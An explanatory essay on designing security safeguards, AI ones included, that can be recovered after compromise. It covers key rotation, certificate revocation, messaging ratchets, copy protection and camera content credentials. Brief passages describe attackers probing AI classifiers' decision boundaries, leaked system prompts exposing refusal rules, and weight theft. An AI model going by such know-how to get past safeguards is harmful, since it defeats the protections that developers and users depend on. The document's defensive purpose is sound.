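# Designing AI safeguards that can be recovered after they are compromised

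## What it means to recover a compromised safeguard

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits what people can do with an AI system, or that lets them check what a system is or what it has made. Many safeguards depend on keeping one part, such as a secret number or a private list of test questions, away from people who would misuse it. Recoverability concerns what happens after someone gets hold of that part.

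An access key is a long random string that identifies a developer's program to a company that sells the use of an AI model over the internet. Suppose a thief copies the key from carelessly published code and starts running up a bill. When the developer notices, they ask the company for a new key and cancel the old one. The company's servers then refuse the old key, and the whole repair takes minutes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI programs that act on a user's behalf, recommends credentials that last for a single task, which reduces the harm further by giving a thief little time to use a stolen one.

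If someone copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and posts them online, anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines. The company can change its passwords and train a better model, but the copies will still work, and nobody can recall them.

### The safeguards and the terms

Access keys and weights sit near the two ends of a range. The safeguards along it are these:

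- An access key admits its holder to a service, such as a model that a company runs on its own servers.
- A signing key is a secret number with which a camera, a chip or a company signs data, so that other people can check where the data came from. Chips also use signing keys for attestation, a signed statement about what hardware and software they are running.
- A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a provider puts into the text or images its model generates, and that a detector finds with the help of a secret key.
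- A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. Some developers put rules in it that they would rather users did not read.
- A classifier is a model that judges whether to block an input or an output. Attackers who try enough phrasings can learn where its decision boundary runs, meaning the line between what it blocks and what it lets through.
- An evaluation set is a collection of test questions for measuring what a model can do or how safely it behaves. It loses much of its worth when the questions or answers turn up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination.
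- Private weights are a safeguard too, since people who can reach a model only through its developer's servers also have to get past the developer's filters and monitoring.

A compromise is an event that stops a safeguard from giving the protection people relied on it for. The term comes from cryptography, where NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, defines it as the unauthorised disclosure, modification, substitution or use of sensitive key information. AI safeguards need the wider definition above because an attacker can defeat a classifier without stealing anything.

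Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one, on a schedule or after a compromise. Revocation means declaring an old key, certificate or permission invalid so that the verifier, the person, program or service that checks it, will reject it. Recovery means restoring the protection by rotation, revocation, retraining or rebuilding. (NIST uses "key recovery" differently, to mean retrieving a lost key from a backup or an archive.) Residual harm is what the attacker keeps, or can still do, after recovery is complete.

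Recovery is different from robustness, which is the ability to resist an attack. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for image classifiers, which attackers can fool with small, carefully chosen changes to a picture. Researchers usually define robustness as a game. The defender trains and deploys a model, the attacker alters the pictures within agreed limits, and the defender wins if the error rate stays under a threshold. Otherwise the game ends, and the defender can only start again with another defence. Deployed systems keep running after a loss, and losses look likely. The paper cites a test with a wide range of attacks in which the best defence had a robustness of 3.30% on the attack that was most effective against it.

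Dai and colleagues' alternative, which they call adversarial resilience, adds a time limit. When the attacker discovers a new kind of attack at time t′, the model's error rate may temporarily rise to as much as δᵤ. Within a short interval Δt, the defender must release an updated model whose error on the new attack is at most δₖ, the stricter limit that already applied to known attacks. The updated model must also stay accurate on ordinary pictures. This is essentially a definition of recovery. The interval starts when the attacker finds the attack, which may be well before the defender learns of it, so slow detection counts as slow recovery, which seems right. However, the definition limits only the error rate during the interval and leaves out residual harm, the damage the attacker does in that time.

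"Resilience" also commonly means that a service stays online. A chatbot that answers every request promptly while a stolen key still works is resilient in that sense, but its safeguard has not been recovered. Recovery can conflict with staying online, because cancelling a stolen key also cuts off any legitimate program that still uses it.

### Kerckhoffs and the changeable key

Soldiers and diplomats had to plan for lost secrets long before there were computers. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published the first half of a long article on military ciphers. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, separated a cipher for a brief exchange between a few people from a system that an army's commanders would use among themselves for an unlimited time. Commanders in the field cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they should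 carry nothing that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. For a system of that sort he set six conditions, which Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, give in a close English translation. In paraphrase:

1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience.
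3. The correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without great mental effort or a long list of rules.

Cryptographers call the second condition Kerckhoffs's principle, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs wanted the key to stay secret, but not the material part of a cipher, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and devices. If many officers hold a secret dictionary, the enemy may capture it in any engagement that one of them takes part in, and on that ground alone he condemned the French army's current dictionary. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used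 it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

The idea of revocability goes back to the third condition, though Gantmann and Akhawe think people tend to forget its clause about replacing the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the second and third conditions together as a general rule to keep secrets to a minimum and make them easy to replace. The two conditions depend on each other. If the enemy may have the cipher machine, the correspondents need to be able to replace the key when they lose that too. A new key helps only if the rest of the system is still secure in enemy hands.

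Kerckhoffs argued that the ability to change keys does not excuse a weak cipher. Some of his contemporaries thought it did. They said that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough if the keys can be changed. He answered that many messages matter for longer than a day, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has solved one dispatch, they can immediately read every later one in the same key, and an army in which many people send orders will keep using that key for some time. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential to any system, but he also called it a deceptive advantage (*un avantage trompeur*) that nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. People today can distribute new keys faster than couriers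 could, but they can still only replace a key that they know or suspect has been compromised.

### Why a changeable secret beats a hidden design

If a designer ignores Kerckhoffs and relies on hiding the whole mechanism, the safeguard is hard to recover once the mechanism leaks. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, points out that if a design has to stay secret for the system to be secure, then it is really part of the key and should be treated as such. It makes a very poor key, because replacing it means inventing a new mechanism, building it, and getting it to everyone who used the old one. An ordinary key is short and easy to change, as Schneier notes in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004). *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, says of protection that rests on a secret algorithm that "once broken it cannot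 be repaired."

A second advantage of separating the mechanism from its keys is that many reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering the protection. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommend the separation for this reason in their design principles, in a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars* (2005). *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which applies this history to AI, concedes that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder but objects to relying on it.

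Cryptography is mathematical, so a designer can put everything that must stay secret into one key. Schneier's 2002 essay warns that other systems don't allow this. His example is airline security, which has dozens of potential secrets, including the design of the cockpit door, the settings of the bomb-sniffing equipment and the procedures for screening passengers. Exposing any one of them can break the system, and no one has found a way to compress them into something that can be swapped. Several AI safeguards are more like airline security than cryptography. A classifier's boundary comes from training, and people may have written an evaluation set question by question, so neither can be replaced with the output of a random number generator, as a key can.

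### Four questions to ask after a compromise

Four questions show how far a given safeguard lets its owner recover:

1. Would the defender notice?
2. What replaces the lost part, and at what cost?
3. Does the old part stop working?
4. What residual harm remains?

A compromise is hard to notice because someone who copies a secret, or works it out, leaves the original in place. Kerckhoffs tells how Henri IV of France intercepted coded letters from his domestic enemies to the Spanish government and had the mathematician François Viète find the key. The king then followed their plotting for nearly two years. His enemies could presumably have changed their cipher at any time if they had known it was broken.

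Replacing part of a safeguard takes time and skilled labour as well as money, and for some safeguards the time and labour are the larger burden. Replacement does not by itself stop the old part from working. A developer who obtains a new access key but forgets to cancel the old one has not shut anyone out. Some harm remains even after the old key is cancelled, because the developer cannot take back any private data the thief obtained with it, and somebody has to pay any charges the thief ran up.

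### The two conditions that make rotation work

Replacing a stolen access key goes so well because of two facts about it, and neither holds for every secret.

Revoking a stolen access key works because the key is useful only while a verifier accepts it, and the defender can make the verifier reject it. A server checks the key against a list, and once the company removes it from the list, the thief can no longer use it. NIST accordingly treats revocation as notifying everyone who uses or relies on the key that it is no longer valid. This is easy with one server, but harder when there are many verifiers or when they belong to other people. The blog post "The Keys to the Sydney Subway", in the archive *Entries Tagged "secrecy"*, describes the theft of master keys that could open and start every train in the metropolitan area. The verifiers in that case were the locks, so revoking the keys would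 have required changing the locks on every train.

Some secrets can be used without a verifier, so revoking them does not stop someone who already has them. Someone who has recorded encrypted messages and later steals the key can decrypt those messages even after the owner revokes the key. Likewise, anyone who has a copy of leaked model weights can run the model.

The other condition is that the new secret must be statistically independent of the old one, so that knowing the old secret does not help anyone guess the new one. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the defender draws a replacement at random, a thief who knows the old key still faces all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. NIST calls this kind of replacement re-keying and contrasts it with key update, where the defender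 computes each new key from the previous one. A thief who holds any key in that chain and knows the procedure can compute all the later ones. NIST forbids key update in US federal applications.

A written rule is harder to replace after a leak than a key is. Suppose a developer's hidden instructions tell a model to refuse questions about making nerve agents, and the text leaks. The developer can reword the rule, but the new version has to forbid the same things to do its job. The leak helped the attacker by showing what the rule forbids and what it fails to mention, and the attacker doesn't need the new wording to use that knowledge. Even the wording is much less uncertain than a new key. If the developer has a thousand equally good wordings to choose from, the attacker's uncertainty is roughly ten bits, against 128 for the key. Any random string can replace a key because a key has no meaning,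 but a rule is useful for its meaning, so the developer has to preserve that meaning in the new version.

A safeguard can meet one condition and fail the other. The developer who rewords the instructions controls the servers that use them and can withdraw the old text immediately, but the new text reveals much of the same information. A company whose model weights have leaked can train an entirely unrelated replacement, but the leaked model will still work as well as it did before.

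Replacing a compromised key can fail to restore security even when the new key is random and the server carries out the change as instructed. NIST prescribes re-keying after a compromise only if the re-keying scheme itself is still sound. If the attacker still has access to the machine that generates the new key, the attacker gets that key too.

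## How key management recovers from a stolen key

NIST compares a cryptographic key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe is useless against someone who knows the combination. Its *Recommendation for Key Management* tells US federal agencies, and anyone else who chooses to follow it, how to look after a key from its creation to its destruction. The current edition is Revision 5, from May 2020. NIST released a draft of Revision 6 in December 2025 and took comments until February 2026, but the draft is not yet final, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting.

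### The life of a key

The draft traces a key through five states:

- **Pre-activation.** The key exists, but its owner may not yet protect anything with it.
- **Active.** The owner protects data with the key, by encrypting or signing, or processes data that is already protected, by decrypting it or checking a signature.
- **Suspended.** The owner stops using the key on new data for a while, perhaps because they suspect a theft and want to investigate before starting a costly replacement.
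- **Compromised.** The owner has reason to doubt that the key is still secret or unaltered.
- **Destroyed.** The owner has erased every copy they hold.

Revision 5 has a sixth state, "deactivated", for expired keys that people still need for reading old data.

NIST treats suspicion of theft as enough for an owner to declare a key compromised. A suspended key can return to active use if an investigation finds no compromise, but a compromised key can never be reactivated.

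After a key is compromised, its owner must revoke it and stop using it to protect new data. They destroy a private signing key immediately, since its only use is to make new signatures and a thief's signatures would look the same as theirs. Destroying a key that decrypts stored files could lock the owner out of their own data, so NIST allows them to keep decrypting with it under controlled conditions, as long as everyone who uses the data knows the risk.

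A stolen signing key also casts doubt on old signatures, because the thief can backdate new ones. Suppose someone receives a signed message on day 1, and a thief takes the signing key on day 15. The receiver can still trust the message if they have held it since day 1, or if a reliable timestamp shows when the sender signed it. Without such evidence, nobody can tell whether the signature is genuine.

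### Planning for a theft

NIST asks organisations to write a recovery plan before they need it and to keep it where staff can find it. The plan should identify the people to notify and the people who will do the work, explain how to obtain new keys, and include an inventory of every key and its location. It should require verifiers to check whether a key has been revoked. Someone also has to check that every affected key is replaced, and work out which information the thief may have read and which signatures are in doubt.

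Recovery is harder when more people or machines depend on the key. Two people who share a key can easily replace it between themselves, but if thousands of machines share it, they all need to learn of the theft and receive a replacement by a route that the thief does not control. NIST advises sending news of a stolen shared key only to those affected, to avoid encouraging others to exploit it. An organisation can speed up recovery by distributing spare keys in advance, but a thief might take the spares too.

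A plan that begins with notifying people doesn't help if nobody knows about the theft. NIST calls an undetected compromise the worst kind, and recommends designing the system so that any one stolen key exposes as little as possible. Each key should have a single purpose, protect a limited amount of data, and expire.

### How much rotation helps

A key's cryptoperiod is how long its owner authorises its use. A short cryptoperiod gives attackers less time to steal the key or work it out mathematically, and less data to read if they succeed. NIST suggests one to three years for a private signing key, and a day or a week for a key that encrypts very large numbers of other keys. It describes these figures as rough, and bases them less on the strength of the mathematics than on the chance of someone gaining access to the key, which grows over time.

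Suppose a company rotates a key every T days and refuses the old one as soon as it is replaced. A thief copies the key at a time equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, and nobody notices. The thief can then use the key for T/2 days on average and T days at most. Rotation every 90 days therefore leaves the thief 45 days on average, and rotation every 7 days leaves 3.5.

Suppose the company notices the theft after d days and takes another r days to replace the key. The thief loses access after a = d + r days, or at the next scheduled rotation if that comes sooner. On average, the thief can use the key for a − a²/(2T) days if a is less than T, and T/2 days otherwise.

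| Detection delay plus replacement time | Average use with 90-day rotation | Average use with 7-day rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft never noticed | 45 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 + 5 days | 28.2 days | 3.5 days |
| 10 + 2 days | 11.2 days | 3.5 days |
| 12 + 12 hours | 0.99 days | 0.93 days |

Frequent rotation is most useful to a company that is bad at noticing thefts. If a company can detect a theft and replace the key within a day, weekly rotation adds almost no protection. Scheduled changes can also take longer to shut out a thief than the calculation assumes, because companies often accept the old key alongside the new one for a while to avoid cutting off legitimate users. With weekly rotation, a two-day overlap raises the average time that a stolen key keeps working after an unnoticed theft from 3.5 days to 5.5.

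How long a thief can use a stolen key is only a rough guide to the harm. If the thief needs one hour to download a customer database, weekly rotation has a 1 in 168 chance of interrupting the download. Rotation can also add risks. NIST warns that where people distribute keys by hand, changing keys more often may expose them more.

### Certificates and why revocation fails

Replacing a key is harder when strangers have to check it. A bank's website has a private key, which the bank keeps, and a public key, which browsers use to check that the site they have reached holds the private one. To confirm that the public key belongs to the bank, a browser relies on a certificate, a statement linking the key to the website's name, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers come with a list of the authorities they trust. Camera makers and chip makers use certificates in a similar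 way.

If someone steals the bank's private key, they can impersonate the bank to anyone whose internet traffic they can redirect. The bank can get a new key and certificate, but the authority's signature on the old certificate is still mathematically valid, so the authority has to tell browsers to reject that certificate. The two main ways to do this are to publish a certificate revocation list, which is a signed list of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, and to run a server that reports whether an individual certificate has been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

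Neither method works unless the browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked. Most browsers accepted a certificate when the status server did not respond, because browser makers did not want every server failure to block a website. But a thief who can redirect a victim's traffic can usually block the status check too. In 2012, Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared these checks to a seat belt that breaks in a crash. Chrome stopped making online checks by default that year and began downloading a short list of important revocations instead. Firefox now downloads a compressed list that covers far more revocations.

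Owners can also fail to ask for revocation. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers read private keys from web servers' memory. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) found that three weeks later, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87% of them.

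A break-in at the authority itself is worse because, as NIST points out, a thief with an authority's private key can sign false revocation lists as well as false certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed one for Google's domains. Someone used that certificate to spy on people in Iran until a user there noticed it in late August. Browser makers then had to send out updates to remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities.

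Expiry avoids many of these problems, because the browser needs only an accurate clock to reject an expired certificate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate in stages:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
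| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, already offers certificates that last about six days, and it shut down its OCSP service in 2025.

If a website changes its key with each certificate and always uses the maximum life, the schedule reduces the average time a thief can use a stolen key unnoticed from 199 days to 23.5. However, the schedule limits only the certificate's life, and NIST notes that an owner may renew a certificate with the same public key. Certificates are public, so a thief who has the private key can use the renewed certificate as easily as the old one.

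### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Messaging programs can change keys much more often than websites do, even with every message. Forward secrecy means someone who steals today's key cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means a conversation becomes secure again after a theft, once the participants have mixed in fresh secrets.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret, C₀. Each phone puts C₀ through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to get a key K₁ for the first message and a new secret C₁. The phones delete C₀, and delete K₁ after using it. They then derive K₂ and C₂ from C₁, and repeat these steps for each message. If a thief copies the secrets on Alice's phone after the fifth message, the thief gets C₅ but cannot use it to recover the keys for those five messages, so the messages have forward secrecy. This helps little if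 Alice's phone keeps a readable copy of them.

The thief can still work forwards from C₅ to every later key. The key-update method that NIST forbids in federal applications has this weakness. Alice and Bob need new secrets that the thief cannot compute, which they can create with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Alice picks a random secret number a and sends Bob A = gᵃ mod p, where g and p are public numbers and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Bob picks a random secret number b and sends Alice B = gᵇ mod p. Alice computes Bᵃ mod p, Bob computes Aᵇ mod p, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper who sees A and B has no known practical way to compute the shared result if the numbers are large and well chosen.

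The messaging app Signal uses a method called the Double Ratchet, which mixes a new exchange of this kind into the chain whenever the conversation changes direction. Suppose a thief copies everything on Alice's phone, including her current secret a₁, and then loses access to it. The conversation recovers as follows:

1. Bob's phone picks a new secret, b₂, and sends a reply along with the matching public number, B₂. It protects the reply with a key derived from a₁ and b₂. The thief knows a₁ and can see B₂, so the thief can read this reply.
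2. Alice's phone receives B₂, picks a new secret, a₂, and mixes the shared result of a₂ and b₂ into the chain.
3. Alice's next message carries her new public number, A₂. The thief knows neither a₂ nor b₂, and cannot read this message or the ones that follow.

Alice and Bob could recover without noticing the theft, as long as the thief lost access, Alice's phone picked new numbers that the thief could not predict, and the thief stayed passive. If the thief had instead sent Bob a message in Alice's name with the thief's own public number, Bob's phone would have mixed in the thief's secret, and the real Alice would have been shut out of the conversation. Bob's phone would then probably fail to decrypt her messages, which might alert them that something was wrong.

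### Data the thief has already copied

Neither rotation nor post-compromise security can protect encrypted data that a thief has already copied along with its key. If the data is a company's customer file, the company can make it less useful to the thief by resetting any passwords in it and asking banks to replace the card numbers, but it cannot change the customers' dates of birth or medical histories.

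The thief may also take the encrypted data first and the key years later. NIST recommends assuming that outsiders have kept any encrypted information they could access, so that they can decrypt it later. Forward secrecy helps because the participants have already deleted the keys that a later thief would need.

### HDCP and AACS

Two copy-protection systems show how much recovery depends on decisions made before the first device is sold. Both had to store secret keys in players and televisions, where any buyer could try to extract them.

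Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video between a player and a screen. In the original version, each device has a public 40-bit identifier containing twenty 1s, and a private list of 40 secret numbers. The licensing body computes each list from a master key, a symmetric 40-by-40 table, by adding together the rows that correspond to the 1s in the device's identifier. When two devices connect, they exchange identifiers, and each adds up the numbers in its own list that correspond to the 1s in the other's identifier. Because the table is symmetric, both get the same total, which they use as a shared key.

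Because the scheme uses only addition, attackers who have enough devices' lists can recover the master key by solving linear equations. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that about 40 devices would be enough. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine.

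HDCP could revoke individual devices using lists of banned identifiers that arrived with new films. This did not stop anyone who had the master key, because they could make a working set of secrets for any of about 138 billion valid identifiers. The licensing body could not change the master key either, because every device already sold contained numbers computed from it. A redesigned version, HDCP 2, does not depend on the old master key, but it could not fix the older devices.

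The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, tried to plan for stolen player keys by arranging the keys in a tree. In a simplified version with eight players, each player sits at the end of a branch. There is a key for each player, each pair, each group of four, and the whole set. Every player stores the four keys on its own path, from its individual key up to the one that all eight share.

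At first, the manufacturer encrypts each disc's key once, under the key that all eight players share. If attackers extract player 3's four keys, the manufacturer stops using those keys. On new discs it encrypts the disc key three times: under player 4's individual key, the key for players 1 and 2, and the key for players 5 to 8. Every player except player 3 can decrypt one of these copies without an update. With N players, each player stores log₂N + 1 keys, and revoking one player takes log₂N encrypted copies. For about a billion players, that is 31 stored keys and 30 copies. AACS uses a more efficient tree, which Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech published in 2001. It can revoke r players with at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies, but each player has to store more keys.

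A programmer using the name muslix64 found the keys to individual HD DVDs in the memory of a computer running a software player, and in December 2006 released a tool for copying the discs. In February 2007 another attacker found a key that opened every disc released until then. The licensing authority revoked the software players involved, their makers gave customers updates with new keys, and discs that the old keys could not open reached shops in May. By the end of that month, attackers had published a key for the new discs too.

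As designed, revocation stopped the old key from opening new discs. But the authority needed about three months to respond, while the attackers could quickly succeed again because the updated software still ran on computers they controlled. Attackers could also hide which player to revoke by publishing only the keys to individual discs and keeping the player's keys secret. AACS included a method for tracing such leaks, but tracing takes time. Revocation also could not protect discs already in people's homes, because the manufacturer could not encrypt them again.

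### Replacing an algorithm

A new key does not help much if the weakness is in the algorithm, the mathematical procedure that uses the key. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

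Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery. Prince advised people to assume that it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of algorithms behind most website certificates. The joint statement does not confirm this, but assuming it is sensible for planning, since organisations already had to replace both.

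The replacements were ready. According to the joint statement, NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's approach to the change in October. It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their migration several years from now, but they have brought it forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

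Replacing an algorithm still takes months, because it is built into far more places than a key. NIST lists software libraries, hardware, operating systems, communications devices and staff procedures among the things an organisation may have to change. The organisation must also coordinate with everyone it exchanges data with. NIST recommends "crypto agility", designing systems so that people can swap algorithms without interrupting the service. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA gave similar advice in December.

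After adding the new algorithm, the owner has to turn the old one off, much as they would revoke a key. If a server still accepts the old algorithm to support customers with older software, an attacker may be able to make a connection use it. The owner also needs to protect software updates early, because an attacker who can forge the signature on an update could use the repair process itself to install malicious code.

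Replacing an algorithm does not protect data that someone recorded while it was encrypted with the old one, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Forward secrecy does not help. An eavesdropper who recorded Alice's and Bob's public numbers and later learns how to break the Diffie–Hellman exchange can compute the shared secrets without stealing anything from either phone. NIST therefore advises planning around how long the data must stay secret. If an algorithm is expected to remain secure until the end of 2050, people should stop using it at the end of 2040 for data that must stay secret for ten years. A newly discovered weakness can bring that cutoff forward without warning, leaving owners with data that must stay secret for longer than the algorithm will protect it.

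A replacement algorithm can also prove weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines every hard mathematical problem that public-key cryptography could rest on.

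As a precaution, two computers can combine an old and a new algorithm when they agree on a key, so that an attacker has to break both. This protects against a flaw in the new algorithm only as long as the old one remains secure.

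## Signing keys in cameras and AI hardware

A camera maker can put a signing key in a camera so that newspapers can check where a photograph came from. A chip maker can put one in a processor so that a customer can check what software is running on a machine in someone else's building. In both cases the maker has sold the device and no longer controls it, so recovery depends on the maker, the device's owner and whoever checks the signatures.

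### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a widely used standard for signing photographs, video and other media. The signed record, called a Content Credential, is data attached to the file, so people can strip it off, whereas a watermark, the other common way to mark content, is part of the picture.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes what a camera does when someone takes a photograph:

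1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. They include details of the camera.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture. The hash becomes one of the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a document called a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.

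Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed record later and keep the earlier one.

As with websites, a certificate authority vouches for the public key that matches the private one. A Nikon owner, for example, loads a certificate from an outside vendor onto the camera, according to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities, and its security guidance requires every verifier to recognise them. Any organisation running a certificate authority can join the list if it meets the published requirements (C2PA white paper, 2025).

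A verifier recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list. It should also check that the certificate was valid and unrevoked when the camera signed. If all these checks pass, someone with the private key signed this exact picture. The scene may still be fake, because a working camera will also sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

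Checking revocation requires knowing when the camera signed. A thief with the key can backdate the camera's own record of the time. To guard against this, the signer can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamp authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these services.

Suppose a camera signs a photograph on 1 March, a timestamp authority stamps it on 2 March, and a thief copies the camera's key on 10 March. The camera's maker can have the key's certificate revoked with effect from 10 March. Verifiers can still accept the photograph years later, because its timestamp shows that it was signed before the theft. They should reject any picture signed with that key if its timestamp is from 10 March or later, or if it has no timestamp. To backdate a forgery, the thief would also have to steal the timestamp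 authority's key.

This works less well if the photographer is slow to get a timestamp. A picture that the camera signed on 1 March but nobody timestamped until 12 March looks the same as a forgery. Cameras often have no internet connection when they take a picture, so such delays could be common. Since version 2.1, from September 2024, the standard has allowed people to add a timestamp to a file afterwards, but that only proves the signature existed by the date of the timestamp.

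The maker also needs to know when the theft happened. If it discovers the theft in June and cannot date it, the safe choice is to revoke everything signed with the key since the earliest date the thief could have had it. Genuine photographs from that period then lose their credentials too.

### Nikon revokes every certificate

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware (built-in software) that made its Z6 III camera the first Nikon product to support C2PA credentials. The camera supports them through a service for news organisations and others who need people to trust their pictures.

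About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer, found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. The Z6 III has a multiple exposure mode that can overlay a new shot on a picture already on the memory card. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a second Z6 III that had no certificate, then moved the card to the camera that had one. There he overlaid a black frame, taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and a public checking tool accepted it, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported. Over the following weeks he also got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

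Horshack got the camera to sign pictures that its firmware should have rejected, without stealing the key or breaking any cryptography. This kind of compromise is harder to recover from than an ordinary key theft, because a camera with the same firmware would sign the same false pictures with a new key. Nikon needed to change the firmware first. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could either reject unsigned pictures as input to a multiple exposure or stop signing multiple exposures altogether.

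Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. By the next day it had suspended the service, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, which Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported.

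The revocation affected honest photographers as well as Horshack. Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Timestamps could not restore trust in these pictures, because the flaw had been in the firmware from the first day and no earlier signatures were trustworthy. Signing the pictures again with a new certificate would not have helped much either, because a new signature can show only that the photographer vouches for a file today, not that a camera recorded the scene months ago.

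The service had been open for about nine days, so presumably few such pictures existed. If Horshack had found the flaw after three years, Nikon would have had to choose between invalidating three years of news photographs and leaving any forgeries among them valid.

Nikon could not complete the revocation alone. Suspending the service stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which a forger could avoid doing.

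This would not have mattered if verification tools had rejected the revoked certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that the available tools did not check for revocation by default, much like the web browsers that ignored a failed status check. When Horshack made a tool perform the check, his false pictures failed it. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to make the check automatic. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also noted that Nikon had no control over the tools.

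Nikon stopped issuing certificates within days, but the service was still disabled almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Canon (2026) announced its own C2PA system for news organisations in May that year, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates and applies trusted timestamps.

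Even after a maker fixes its firmware, some owners will not install the update. PetaPixel hoped Nikon would be able to stop cameras with older firmware from signing. Processor makers already have a procedure for this.

### Attestation and what AI safety proposals use it for

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that, in principle, the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. This is called a trusted execution environment, and using one is called confidential computing. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program, in an area called an enclave, and its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a shared server.

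Attestation lets customers check remotely that the isolation is real. The machine computes a hash of the protected program, adds the version of its security firmware, and signs both with an attestation key. The customer's software checks the signature using a certificate from the processor's maker, compares the hash with that of the program it expected, and decides whether the firmware is recent enough. If all three checks pass, the software sends the customer's confidential data to the machine.

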